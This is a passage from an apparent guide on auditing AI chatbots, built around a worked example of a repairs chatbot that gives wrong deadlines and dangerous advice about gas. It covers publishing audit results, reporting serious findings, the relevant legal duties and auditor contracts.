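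> Alder Row paid Tarn Testing to check whether our chatbot tells tenants the right deadline for a repair. Tarn tested version 4.2 on a copy of the live service from 2 to 13 November 2026. It asked 450 questions in English and 150 in Polish, picked at random from six months of tenants' messages, and its staff compared every answer with our repairs policy of 1 September 2026. The chatbot gave a wrong deadline or no deadline 3 times in English (0.7%, with a true rate probably between 0.2% and 1.9%) and 6 times in Polish (4%, with a true rate probably between 1.8% and 8.5%). Our limit was 2% in each language, so the chatbot did not pass in Polish. Until we have repaired and retested it, we ask you to phone us to confirm any deadline you received in Polish. Tarn did not test questions about rent or complaints, other languages, phone calls, attempts to trick the chatbot, or any change after 13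 November, and it gave no opinion on the chatbot as a whole. These results expire on 13 February 2027, or earlier if we make a change that could affect them.

The counts let readers work out the percentages. They also make it harder for Alder Row to announce only the combined figure by saying that its chatbot "got 98.5% of questions right". Alongside the version number, Alder Row could publish a hash of the chatbot's instructions. This would keep the instructions private but let a later auditor confirm that they hadn't changed.

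Gerchick and colleagues recommend several of these details for hiring audits, including a version number and the dates of the data. They also want employers to post each new audit at a new web address and leave the old ones up. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that Local Law 144 lets employers leave out some data, such as a particular period, if they disclose the choice. The list of exclusions in the Alder Row statement likewise discloses what was left out.

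The contract should require the auditor's approval for any public mention of the audit, and let the auditor publish a correction if the operator misquotes the audit. Tarn could then object to the 98.5% claim without breaking its duty of confidentiality.

### Who should hear about a serious finding

Some findings are too urgent to hold for the final report or a public statement. Suppose Tarn is testing repair deadlines and notices that the chatbot tells a tenant who smells gas to book a repair within five working days. Tarn should phone a named manager at Alder Row straight away and send the conversation. Alder Row can then add a filter the same afternoon that answers any message about gas with the emergency number. Some of the earlier results will need retesting after the change, but fixing the problem quickly is worth the extra work.

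Next, Alder Row should search its logs for tenants who asked about gas and contact them. A notice on the website isn't enough, because tenants who already have an answer have no reason to look for a correction. Meanwhile, Tarn can send the question to the bare model. If the model gives the same advice, its developer should get a report within a day or so, with the tenant's details removed, because other landlords may be using the same model.

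Suppliers also need to warn operators about known faults. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine a news site whose AI tool adds a poll to a story about a woman's death, inviting readers to guess how she died. In their example, the supplier knew that the tool produced controversial polls and had banned some words, but it never retested the tool or told the editors. In October 2023, Microsoft's news service attached a similar poll to a real *Guardian* story about a woman's death. Farley and Lansang propose audits that governments require and oversee, which could catch such a fault earlier. An operator can also require the supplier by contract to report known faults.

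Only some of these warnings are legal duties:

| Who should hear | When | What the law requires | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | The same day | Usually only what the contract provides | A standard deadline for auditors |
| The developer or supplier | Once tests point to its part of the system | The EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the provider, once those rules apply | The same duty for ordinary chatbots |
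| Affected users | As soon as the operator can identify them | EU data-protection law requires a warning if a leak of personal data puts people at high risk | A general duty to correct harmful answers |
| A regulator | Within the legal deadline, or at once if lives are at risk | EU data-protection law normally gives an operator 72 hours to report a leak of personal data; the AI Act will add serious incidents in high-risk systems | A duty on the auditor to report if the operator doesn't act |

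The gas answer reveals no personal data, and a repairs chatbot probably isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act. So the most dangerous finding in the example might trigger none of the duties in the table, though housing and safety law could still impose others. If the chatbot instead showed one tenant another tenant's address, the 72 hours would start when Alder Row became aware of the leak, which could be when it read Tarn's message. An auditor should therefore send such a message to someone who will read it that day.

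The hardest case is an operator that hears about the gas answer and does nothing. Under an ordinary confidentiality clause, Tarn would have to choose between breaking its contract and leaving tenants in danger, although some countries' laws protect people who report a danger to the public. The contract should settle this before testing starts. It could define a serious finding as one with a realistic risk of injury, a leak of personal data, a large financial loss or an action that the system had no authority to take. It could also allow the auditor to warn the regulator without permission if lives are at risk and the operator has not acted within 24 hours. If an operator refuses to sign such a clause, the auditor learns before the work begins that the operator may try to keep a danger quiet.
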